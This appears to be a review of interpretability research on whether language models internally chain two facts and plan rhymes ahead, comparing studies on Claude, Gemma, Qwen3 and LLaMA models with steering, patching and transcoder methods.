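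To test the step from the song to the singer, the researchers took the residual stream at the end of the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the model's own output stage to it, as if there were no further layers. They recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of", and checked whether the original wording gave a higher log probability. If the wording made no difference, the original would score higher half the time.

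For the step from the singer to his mother, they compared the model's predictions on the two-hop prompt (p₂) with those on the simple prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" (p₁). Their consistency score is

−½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

where H is cross-entropy, which is larger when two sets of predictions disagree. They calculated whether a tiny push in the direction that strengthens "Stevie" would also raise this score. Again, chance is one half. The table gives the highest rate at any layer.

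| What the researchers tested | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song to singer, changing the song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Song to singer, changing the relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Singer to mother | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it. This could help explain an older observation, which Yang and colleagues cite, that as models grow, they learn single facts faster than they learn to combine them.

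When the song changed, both steps succeeded on the same prompt in up to 46% of cases for the 7B model, against 25% by chance. This is not strong evidence that the steps are linked, because two independent events with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.64 would coincide about 45% of the time. The model was apparently not much more likely to recall Stevie Wonder on the prompts where recalling him was useful.

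The averages hide large differences between question types. When the question named a national anthem and asked for the country's president, the step from country to president succeeded in 84%, 89% and 82% of cases in the three models. The step from a person's university to its founder was about as reliable. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed Yang and colleagues' threshold for strong evidence of the whole path. They describe such a path as used in more than 80% of prompts, but their threshold for both steps together was 64% (80% of 80%).

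The test is also easy to pass, because any increase counts, however small, and the model needn't give the right answer. Yang and colleagues were looking for any trace of the path, even where something else mostly determined the output. Their results show that the bridge entity has some influence on the output for many kinds of question, but not how often it determines the answer.

### Does the bridge entity arrive too late?

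Many models can recall each of two facts and still fail to combine them. Biran and colleagues propose that the order of the layers is responsible. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can look up Lennon's spouse only in layers 10 to 15. If it identifies "Lennon" by layer 8, it can still look up "Ono". If it doesn't identify "Lennon" until layer 18, the layers that could have supplied "Ono" have already run, and the model can't return to them.

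To find out when the bridge entity appears, Biran and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes. They copied the vector at the last token of "Imagine" into another prompt that lists names followed by short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East"), and let the model continue. If the continuation was about John Lennon, they concluded that the vector encoded him.

They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. Each group had 172 to 656 questions per model, sampled to balance the types of bridge entity, so the group sizes don't give an overall success rate. The bridge entity was readable at "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, nearly always in the early layers, and was often readable even when the final answer was wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this study and a later one for the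 finding that a model's higher layers often fail to use the bridge entity even when the model retrieves it correctly.

Biran and colleagues tested their explanation by back-patching. They saved the vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer. This let the model process its partial result through some of its layers a second time. They tried this at the end of "Imagine" and at the end of the whole prompt.

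| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity first readable, correct answers | Bridge entity first readable, failures | Failures fixed at "Imagine" | Failures fixed at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
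| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching repaired between a third and two thirds of the failures, even though it adds no information. In those cases the models already had the information they needed, and extra computation let them use it.

However, a failure counted as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. The figures therefore reflect the best pair for each question, which nobody would know in advance. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method.

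The evidence that the bridge entity appears too late is weaker. It appeared later in the failures for four of the six models, but only LLaMA 3 8B shows a delay of at least three layers. In Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in the failures, yet back-patching fixed more of them than in any other model. A late bridge entity therefore can't fully explain the failures. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching also worked better at the end of the prompt, and Biran and colleagues think the process more often breaks down there.

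*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges sequential recall more directly, using questions that need up to four facts. If a model resolves one entity after another, each should become readable at a deeper layer than the one before. But at the end of the prompt, the final answer was often readable at an earlier layer than the intermediate entities. On four-fact questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable at the end of the prompt at an earlier layer than the first intermediate entity did even at the subject of the question. These inversions became more common as the number of facts grew.

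Biran and colleagues also found a mild version of this. At the end of the prompt, the answer became readable before the bridge entity did in three of the six models, on average. This is still consistent with their account because the bridge entity had appeared even earlier, at "Imagine". The four-fact result in Llama 3 rules out that explanation for longer questions.

Those models may still recall the intermediate facts, because a decoding method can miss an entity that is present in a form the method can't read. Decoding an entity also doesn't show whether the model uses it. The timing test on Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence of sequential recall because it used interventions, and changing the bridge entity worked at earlier layers than changing the answer. There is good evidence that models recall the bridge entity before the answer on two-fact questions they get right, but not that lateness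 is the general reason they fail.

### Facts that a model learns separately

The results so far concern facts from a model's original training, where the filters may always have missed a shortcut. Balesni and colleagues removed this possibility in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) by inventing the facts, so that no text could have linked a question's subject to its answer. They fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on made-up statements about made-up people, then asked questions that required two of those statements.

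The models failed to combine two invented facts that they had learned from separate documents. This failure became known as the two-hop curse. The models could succeed when both facts appeared in the same document, or when one fact was invented and the other was already known to them.

One possible explanation follows from the layer-order idea, though the experiment doesn't test it. Fine-tuning on a sentence about a person teaches the model to retrieve a fact when that person's name is in the text, starting from the earliest layers. In a two-hop question, the name isn't in the text. The model infers it partway through the network, where fine-tuning hasn't taught the model to use it. Facts that have appeared in thousands of contexts may be retrievable at more layers.

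Models often fail even at the easier combination of one invented fact and one familiar one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) uses 1,380 such questions from Balesni and colleagues' benchmark. For example, a model learns which real bridge a fictional Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at, and is then asked about a property of that bridge. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 17% on one model and 11% on Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 could supply the familiar fact on its own 66% of the time, so not knowing that fact explains only some of the failures.

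A modified form of fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy to 0.41. It trains the model to represent the newly learned entity, while processing a question, as the original model does when reading the entity's name. The researchers look for this match across layers 2 to 24, which they call the reading window. The improvement suggests that the rest of the network can use a bridge entity only if it is represented in the right form. This fits the finding that only a small part of Claude's activity about an implied China had much effect on its answers.

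Models can also fail at two-step questions when the prompt supplies the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that gave the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked about one of those others. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of their advantage over guessing.

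Much stronger models have less difficulty with this. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the best recent ones could reliably track data through five or six steps without writing anything down. The lack of a two-hop mechanism in a small open-weight model is therefore poor evidence that a frontier model lacks one, and finding one in a frontier model is poor evidence that a small model has it.

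## How strong was the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes?

When a model completes a couplet, the rhyme comes several words after the prompt, not immediately after it like the answer to a two-hop question. The model writes one token at a time, yet the second line has to end in a word that both makes sense and rhymes with the end of the first.

To write a rhyming line, a model could improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan by choosing a candidate for the last word before it starts the line.

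Improvisation can produce good rhymes, so good rhymes alone don't show planning. But a model that improvises can also start a line that is hard to end with a rhyme. For example, if the first line ends in "grab it" and the model continues with "He was so hungry that he started to", the next word has to be a verb, so neither "rabbit" nor "habit" fits. To end on "rabbit", the model has to choose earlier words that a noun can follow.

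Planning a rhyme has two parts. In forward planning, the model holds a representation early in the text that causes a particular word or rhyme several tokens later. In backward planning, it chooses the intermediate words so that they lead up to the planned word. A model might do the first without the second. It could represent "rabbit" from the start of the line, choose the intermediate words without regard to it, and use "rabbit" only if the sentence happened to allow it.

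Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes. They expected to find two parallel paths, one for the sense and one for the rhyme, that met at the last word. This makes it less likely that they read planning into the graph because they hoped to find it.

### The carrot and the rabbit

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" backwards through an attribution graph and found that an important part of the circuit was at the newline token, which separates the two lines.

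Features active on "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". The rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, and those promoted "say rabbit" features just before the last word. The full graph also contained features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

"Habit" is better evidence than "rabbit" that the sound of "grab it" had produced a set of candidate rhymes. "Rabbit" might be active at the newline only because the first line mentions a carrot, but "habit" has no connection to carrots.

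The researchers then intervened at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the rhyming feature instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. That ending still made sense, because a jaguar can also be starving, but it no longer rhymed. When they injected a feature for "green", Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme either.

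The change to "habit" is the best evidence of what Haiku does without interference, because the researchers added nothing and Haiku used the other candidate already present at the newline.

### Steering at one token after another

Lindsey and colleagues tested where the plan has its effect by repeating one intervention at different tokens. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and recorded how likely a different final word became. The intervention had an effect only at the newline, so the newline was the planning site, the token position whose internal activity determines the later rhyme.

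Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features adds little to this result because they were active only at the newline, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. Injecting "green" is more informative because the researchers could do it at any position. If the injection had worked simply by pushing the model to output "green", it should have worked best right before the last word, but it had no effect there.

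This may be because the "green" feature seems to represent the word without directly triggering it as the next output. The feature came from a different poem and responds to "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Later parts of the circuit apparently use such a representation as a plan only when it is at the newline.

This test measured the probability of the last word with the rest of the second line already in place, so the injection can't have worked only by changing how the line began and thereby changing its ending. Improvisation gives no reason to expect this dependence on the newline.

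### Does the line lead up to the planned word?

These results support forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". Hunger can be compared to a rabbit, but it is more natural to say that hunger is a habit than that it is like one.

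The researchers also had Haiku rewrite the entire second line under each intervention, drawing 500 samples each time to estimate how often each final word occurred. Haiku restructured the sentence to reach the new ending.

The broadest test used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words once on every poem, that is 35 lines out of 50.

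One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without intervention Haiku ended the second line in "night". Injecting "green" changed the line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" made it end in "a lone white rabbit". In another poem, about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" produced stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The words "meadow", "verdant" and "hop" lead up to the final word, as we would expect if Haiku planned backward from it.

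In these examples, the position of the injected word is stronger evidence of a plan than the related vocabulary is. An injected "rabbit" feature might only make rabbits a topic of the line, which would make words like "hop" more likely. But a topic can come up anywhere in a line, so this would not explain why the injected word came last so often.

One of the published successes for "rabbit" is the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare," which ends in "hare" instead. Either the researchers counted close synonyms as successes or they included this line by mistake. If the injected feature did cause that ending, it carried the meaning of "rabbit" more reliably than the exact word. The exact word matters for a rhyme because "hare" and "rabbit" end in different sounds.

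The 70% result from the test with 25 poems also shows only that Haiku can usually build a line around a word that the experimenters put at the newline, not how often Haiku puts a word there itself.

### How often does Haiku plan without help?

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan.

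If the transcoder misses some plans, Haiku could be planning nearly every rhyme. Otherwise, Haiku improvises about half the time, and the carrot couplet shows only one of its two methods. Haiku could even be planning fewer than half its rhymes, because a feature may be active in a poem without affecting the ending. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the planned word in each poem and see whether the ending changed. The published injection test can't settle this because it adds a plan whether or not one was already there.

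*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reviews the original experiments before testing the idea on small open-weight models. It points out that the position sweep, the most direct evidence that planning happens at the newline, used a single poem. The test on 25 poems doesn't fill this gap because it didn't compare positions.

He also notes that the original paper gives no numerical steering strength for these experiments. If "green" had to be steered unnaturally strongly, as the "synonym" features did in Haiku's antonym circuit, the 70% result is weaker evidence of how Haiku normally writes. This omission matters less for the position sweep, because the same intervention failed at the other positions.

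Jacopin has two smaller complaints. The original paper reports the probability of the new word after the intervention but not before it, and it uses only one hand-picked feature for each condition. The missing initial probability probably matters little, because "green" is a very unlikely word for a starving animal. The choice of feature is harder to dismiss, because other features for the same word might have had weaker effects.

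Anthropic has published neither Haiku's parameters nor the transcoder, so outsiders can't check any of this on Haiku itself. For example, they can't repeat the sweep on a second poem or try a different strength. They can only test whether other models work the same way.

### Three claims to test on other models

Jacopin divides the result into three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The table compares what the original researchers found in the carrot couplet with what we would expect from a model that improvises.

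| Claim | Haiku, carrot couplet | A model that improvises |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes the rhyme at only one position | yes | could also be true |
| That position is the newline before the line | yes | no, it is just before the rhyme word |
| Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line | yes | not needed |

The first row is the easiest to misread. Steering at the last position before the rhyme may simply be pushing the next word, which can happen even in a model that has no plan. If steering works only at that position, the chart still looks like the original sweep, with one tall bar and nothing elsewhere. Jacopin applies this criticism to his own earlier work, which he had described as a replication of the sweep although the steering worked at the final token of the prompt.

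The evidence from Haiku for the three claims is uneven. The sweep supports both claims about position but covers only one poem. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

The claim about features is also the hardest to reject in another model, because that model might represent its plan in a form that the available transcoder doesn't capture. This may have happened in the other half of Haiku's poems. When Jacopin's tests find no evidence for a claim, he therefore calls it "not recovered" rather than refuted.

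Two further distinctions matter for tests on other models. A model could satisfy all three claims and still not plan backwards, because none of them concerns the words in the middle of the line. A model might also plan only a rhyme family, a set of words that rhyme with one another. For example, it could hold "something ending in -ight" at the newline and choose between "night" and "light" only at the end. In Haiku, the candidates at the newline were at least two particular words.

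### A couplet in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has since tested rhyme planning on a newer model, Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that exchanged "spider" for "ant", includes a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". Gurnee and colleagues found "fight" among the words their Jacobian lens picked out at the start of the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight".

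The researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light". Sonnet then wrote "morning" instead of "coming", and the line ended in "morning light". The change to the last word is weak evidence of planning by itself, because the researchers made the swap at every token position, including the one just before the rhyme. The change from "coming" to "morning" is more interesting, because it came a word earlier and suited the new ending. Haiku showed the same kind of effect on the word "like".

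This is evidence of backward planning in a second Claude model, from a method that doesn't depend on transcoders. But it is a single example, and "morning" is only one word before the end. Because the exchange covered every position, it also can't show whether the newline is the planning site in Sonnet too.

Gurnee and colleagues have evidence from more than one poem that planned words are present at the newline. They compared their Jacobian lens with two older tools on six sets of prompts. One set was poetry, and there they looked for the planned rhyme at the newline. The Jacobian lens detected the planned words substantially better than the logit lens, which applies the model's own output stage to activity in earlier layers.

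The other tool, the tuned lens, found almost none of them. It is trained to predict the model's next output, which at the newline is the start of a line, not its rhyme. It can therefore miss words the model has planned for later.

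## Do other models pick a rhyme early and build the line toward it?

The evidence that Haiku builds a line around a planned rhyme comes from a small number of poems, in a model that outsiders can't inspect. Two later studies looked for this behaviour in open-weight models, using far more couplets, and reached different conclusions. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called planning "a universal mechanism", present even in the smallest. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced how five Qwen3 models write couplets and concluded that even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, rarely plans several words ahead.

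Both studies divide planning into a forward and a backward part. They agree on the forward part, since in both, altering the model's activity at the end of the first line changed the rhyme at the end of the second. But this is weak evidence of a plan, because the model has just read a rhyming word at that point, and a model without a plan would also have to look back at that word to finish the second line. The studies disagree about the backward part, which is whether the coming rhyme also influences the words in the middle of the second line.

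### Steering toward a different rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a method practical enough to use on many models, so they did not use transcoders. They chose ten rhyme families, including -ight, -ing and -air, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. For each family, they used 85 lines to work out how to steer the model and kept 20 for testing. They made 20 ordered pairs of families, with each family as the starting rhyme in two pairs and the target in two others.

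To steer from family A to family B, they recorded the residual stream x at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They averaged x over the 85 lines of each family and took the difference:

s = m × (mean of x over B's lines − mean of x over A's lines)

The multiplier m was 1.5. (Their formula uses sums, but their text describes averages.) When the model processed a new line from family A, they added s to the residual stream only at the same layer and token.

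Averaging should cancel out whatever varies from line to line, such as grammar, and leave what the lines of a family have in common. As an invented example, suppose one of the numbers in x averages 2 over the -ing lines and 6 over the -ight lines. With a multiplier of 1.5, the vector adds 1.5 × (6 − 2) = 6, which moves a typical -ing line from 2 to 8, a little past the -ight average. A multiplier of 1 would move it exactly to that average. Maar and colleagues say this often works too, but 1.5 or 2 has a more consistent effect.

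Each model wrote 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, giving 1,000 couplets per family without steering and 1,000 per pair with it. In nearly all the models, steered couplets ended in the target rhyme about as often as ordinary couplets ended in the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions (those not yet trained to follow instructions) of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, both of which rhyme poorly anyway. The steered rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the layer and token that worked best for each pair.

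The steering vector probably did more than swap one word ending for another. Rhyming words often share spelling, so if a model stored "light" and "night" as two tokens each, with the same second token, steering might just replace that token. But between 51% and 72% of the rhyming words were single tokens, depending on the model family, and the results hardly changed when Maar and colleagues kept only the test lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

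They also built a vector in a different way, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that finds features much as a transcoder does but reconstructs the activity at a single place. In Gemma 2 9B, they found one feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and another for words rhyming with "deep". When they steered from the "deep" feature to the "night" feature on a line ending in "weep", the model produced a rhyme for "night" in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

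### Removing the first line

The last word could change in this way even if the rest of the line did not depend on it. To find out whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues used a test they call regeneration. They take a second line that the model has written, delete its last word and the whole first line, and have the model supply a new ending. Without the first line, the model has nothing to rhyme with, so if it still tends to pick a word from the original rhyme family, the remaining words must favour that family.

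One of their examples begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Gemma 2 9B continued it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward an -ight rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the line from the third word on, four words before the rhyme.

In the regeneration test, the model would be given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden" to finish. "Light" is an obvious choice even with the steering off and the bird's wing no longer in the prompt. The unsteered line, cut the same way, is "Soaring above where true joy will", which could end equally well in "sing" or "grow".

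Some matches will occur by chance, because poetic lines often end in words like "light" whatever came before. To estimate how often, Maar and colleagues counted how often the regenerated word belonged to one of the other rhyme families. It belonged to the original family more often than this in all the models. For lines written under steering, the regenerated word belonged to the target family about as often as it belonged to the original family for ordinary lines. Steering could have caused this only through the words it had led the model to write.

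The change at the end of the first line therefore affected the middle of the second in a way that made the target rhyme more likely. But the change may have involved more than the rhyme. Lines ending in "light", "night" and "bright" tend to share imagery, so an average over 85 of them will include that imagery as well as the sound. A vector that makes the model write about light would produce "golden" and then "light" without any plan to rhyme.

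The same problem affects the unsteered couplets. After a first line about the night, the second is more likely to be about the moon, and a line about the moon is more likely than most to end in "light". Maar and colleagues replaced training lines when too many ended in the same word, but this doesn't remove imagery shared across a whole rhyme family. A better control would use first lines that cover the same subjects but end in other sounds. Shared imagery is a less likely explanation for the results in families like -ip or -oat, whose words have little in common besides their sound.

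Regeneration also can't show how early the rhyme begins to affect the line. A model would pass even if it picked the rhyme only two words before the end and then chose a fitting adjective. To study the timing, Maar and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without steering at every token of the second line. Steering changed the most likely next token at more places in larger and instruction-tuned models, but the position of the first change differed much less between model sizes. These measures count any change in the predictions, including changes that don't help the line rhyme.

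### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues also looked for the parts of Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. They steered the model at the newline and picked positions around the middle of the second line where this had strongly changed the next prediction. They then ran the model without steering, but gave two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, the output these heads had produced under steering. This had a large effect at those positions.

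The table shows the model's raw score for the first token of the steered continuation minus its raw score for the first token of the original one. A negative number means the original token scored higher.

| First line ends in | Original continuation | Steered continuation | No steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
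| pain | in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | where … sing | bathed … light | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In the bird's wing couplet, a difference of −14.5 means "where" was about two million times as likely as "bathed". With steering, "bathed" became about 30 times as likely as "where". Replacing the output of the two heads recovered (2.06 + 14.5) / (3.39 + 14.5), or 93%, of that change. In the last couplet, the two heads recovered two thirds of the change, which was not enough to make the new continuation more likely than the original.

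Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and the newline after it, but they significantly affect the prediction only at certain places, usually toward the end of the second line. Later MLP layers turn the rhyme into particular words. Backward planning could plausibly work this way, because the heads changed a word well before the rhyme.

The figures of 59% to 93% come from four couplets, chosen at places where steering had a strong effect, so they are not an estimate for couplets in general. None of the four rhyme combinations is among the 20 pairs in the main experiment. Maar and colleagues leave open whether other models also rely on so few heads.

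### How Qwen3 finds its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines that Qwen3 32B had written on 43 topics. Five smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each added a second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs like "craze" and "page" that share only a vowel sound. For each model, the researchers took up to 100 of its rhyming couplets and used transcoders to build a graph for the rhyming word.

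One of the couplets from the 14B model is "Fury burns where calm once stayed" followed by "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At the end of the first line, some active features respond to the end of a line of poetry and others to the sound "-ayed". Often one feature responds to the vowel in the sound and another to the final consonant.

The model then begins the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, another group of features becomes active. These features typically respond two to four tokens before the end of a line, and they cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, which end-of-line features mark. The rhyme features there activate similar ones in the second line, and these stay active until the model writes "laid". End-of-line features then lead it to stop.

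The graph can't show what directs the model's attention, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this step by changing the features and letting the model write. When they amplified the near-the-end features fivefold after three tokens of the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. Some lines contained several rhymes, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

With the same features suppressed, these models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that they had all rhymed before. Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line reduced rhyming about as much, although the lines still read fluently.

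They then picked the five heads whose attention to the first line had dropped most when they suppressed the near-the-end features, and redirected that attention to the very start of the text. The rhyming rate fell far below its original 100% but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. These heads therefore seem to carry some, but not all, of the information about the rhyme.

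This circuit looks more like improvisation than like the one in Haiku. Information about the rhyme stays at the end of the first line until the model uses it, and the second line usually shows no sign of a particular planned word. The circuit also resembles what Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, though the two studies agree less on what to call it. In Gemma, two attention heads also attend to the end of the first line, and they matter mostly near the end of the second.

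### Testing whether a steered line suits its new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the activity of the original rhyme features by −3 and inserted the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet at seven times their normal strength. In the largest models, about 40% of the second lines ended in the new rhyme, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Counting vowel-only rhymes raised the success rate to as much as 60%.

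The method probably left some of the original rhyme in place. A program selected the rhyme features by checking whether the short word pieces that activated them most began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. Hanna and Ameisen say most of the features it selected were right, but it missed many. The comparison of 40% with 60% is also slightly generous, because the model could already rhyme all the couplets that were steered.

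Steering also changed the middle of the line in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which departed from their original line earlier when steered than they did through random variation in their output. In the two smallest models, steering changed the wording no more than random variation did. So the rhyme influences earlier words in the larger models. The remaining question is whether the new words make the new rhyme easier to reach.

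Here is an invented example of how Hanna and Ameisen tested this. Suppose they steer the "stayed" couplet toward -ight and the model writes "Hope flickers softly in the night". They remove the last word from this line and from the original, which leaves "Hope flickers softly in the" and "Hope flickers where the shadows". They then steer the model toward -ight again and let it finish both. If the model wrote "softly in the" to lead up to "night", that beginning should produce an -ight word more often than the original one does.

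The models produced the new rhyme about equally often from both beginnings. Hanna and Ameisen also had the models finish the lines without steering. From the beginnings written under steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those beginnings had not ruled it out.

The models produced the original rhyme almost 100% of the time from the original beginnings, because Hanna and Ameisen had included only couplets that the model rhymed successfully. The high rate is therefore not evidence that the original lines prepared for their rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that strong backward planning is absent, though they note that the results for the 8B and 14B models lean slightly toward it.

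### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The choice of models explains less than it might seem to, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and these passed the regeneration test too. Model families do differ, however. Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that Gemma 3 27B comes to rely on the newline for its rhyme, while the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models they tested do not. Maar and colleagues' detailed evidence, including the bird's wing couplet and the two attention heads, comes from Gemma 2 9B, and the Qwen3 models may have nothing equivalent.

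The interventions differ more. A mean-difference vector includes everything that separates the average -ight line from the average -ing line. This makes it effective, but some of its effect on the middle of the line may come from imagery rather than rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that respond to sounds, which isolates rhyme better. But they missed some of those features and used strengths well outside the normal range, so the rhyme information in the models may have been conflicting or distorted. A model that can plan backward might do it badly under those conditions.

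The studies differ most in how they test whether a line leads up to its rhyme. In regeneration, only the words of the line can guide the model to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test keeps the first line and the steering, so the model is directed toward a rhyme whichever beginning it gets. "Hope flickers where the shadows" was not written for an -ight rhyme, but a model already steered toward one can finish it with "fight". The two beginnings can therefore score equally even if one slightly favours the rhyme. If success depends mainly on how well the steering worked on each couplet, a small contribution from the words would be hard to detect.

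Their test could therefore miss weak backward planning, as well as planning in lines that didn't need to change, because many beginnings fit more than one rhyme. Regeneration would pick up a weak preference, but it could also pick up a shared subject or a single well-chosen word just before the end. Maar and colleagues count any excess over chance as evidence, while Hanna and Ameisen wanted the new line to do clearly better than the old one.

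Both sets of results would make sense if these models favour words that suit the rhyme, mostly late in the line, without organising the whole line around it. Maar and colleagues found weaker planning in smaller models, which they describe as consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's conclusions. But regeneration can't establish enough to justify the word "universal". A more decisive experiment would combine the two methods by steering only the sound features, then regenerating the last word without the first line or the steering. Neither study reports doing this.

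### A rhyming sound or a particular word?

In Haiku, the candidates at the newline were the words "rabbit" and "habit". Most of the evidence from open-weight models concerns a looser kind of plan, for a whole rhyme family rather than particular words.

Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models toward one word rather than another in the same rhyme family. They had Claude write couplets ending in "night" and couplets ending in "light", and kept only the first lines after which the Gemma model chose the intended word at least 80% of the time. They used the handful left for each word to make a steering vector for the newline, then tested it on a line ending in "tight", which rhymes with both words. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning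 for a specific word may develop only in larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen found that in a small minority of couplets, Qwen3 has an active feature that promotes a specific upcoming word, such as "night", before the model writes it. These features tend to occur when the rhyme word needs a short lead-in, such as "in the" before "night". The researchers looked for them at the token just before the rhyme, where they might only be promoting the next word. To test whether the features could do more, the researchers amplified them to three to seven times their normal strength while the model continued fragments of simple children's stories.

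Some of the results look like planning over a few words. In the unsteered version of one story, a girl sees a cat and starts to follow it. With the "night" feature amplified, she "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature often gave "recurring dream" or "American dream". But strong steering could make the model insert the word where it didn't fit, or repeat it. Hanna and Ameisen counted an output as a success if it contained the word, made sense up to that point and had adapted the preceding words to suit it. Even the 14B model succeeded in only about 10% of cases. The rate was higher in larger models, so they think these features may be an early form of a planning mechanism.

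Nainani, Watts and colleagues had earlier looked for a planned word in the carrot couplet itself (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025). The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word in the line and suppressing it early changed the next word, changed something in between and removed the later word altogether. No group of features met these conditions.

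Features for "habit" began to matter only at the last word. The other features the researchers found in the circuit for that word responded either to sounds like "et" or to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". They think these cues combine at the end to select "habit", and they call this improvisation. The line fits that account, since "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit.

This result counts against planning in small models, but it comes from a single couplet, and the criteria would miss some kinds of plan. A feature for the sound "-abit" might not point to any one word strongly enough to qualify. The researchers also suppressed the features for a word in only one layer at a time, so a plan held in several layers at once could survive. A small model that planned a rhyming sound without choosing a word could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' regeneration test and still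 fail Nainani and colleagues' test.

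## Where in the text do other models hold the coming rhyme?

In Haiku's carrot couplet, injecting "green" changed the rhyme only when done at the newline. The studies of open-weight models changed rhymes by altering activity at the end of the first line, which can mean either the last word, such as "night", or the newline after it. An effect at the newline is much better evidence of a plan.

Every model has to represent "night" when it reads the word, whether or not it plans a rhyme. Suppose a model looks back at "night" only when it needs a rhyme, at the end of the second line. If a researcher replaces its activity at "night" with activity recorded at "day", it will rhyme with "day" instead. The changed rhyme shows that the model used the last word of the first line, but not that it did so before it reached the end of the second line.

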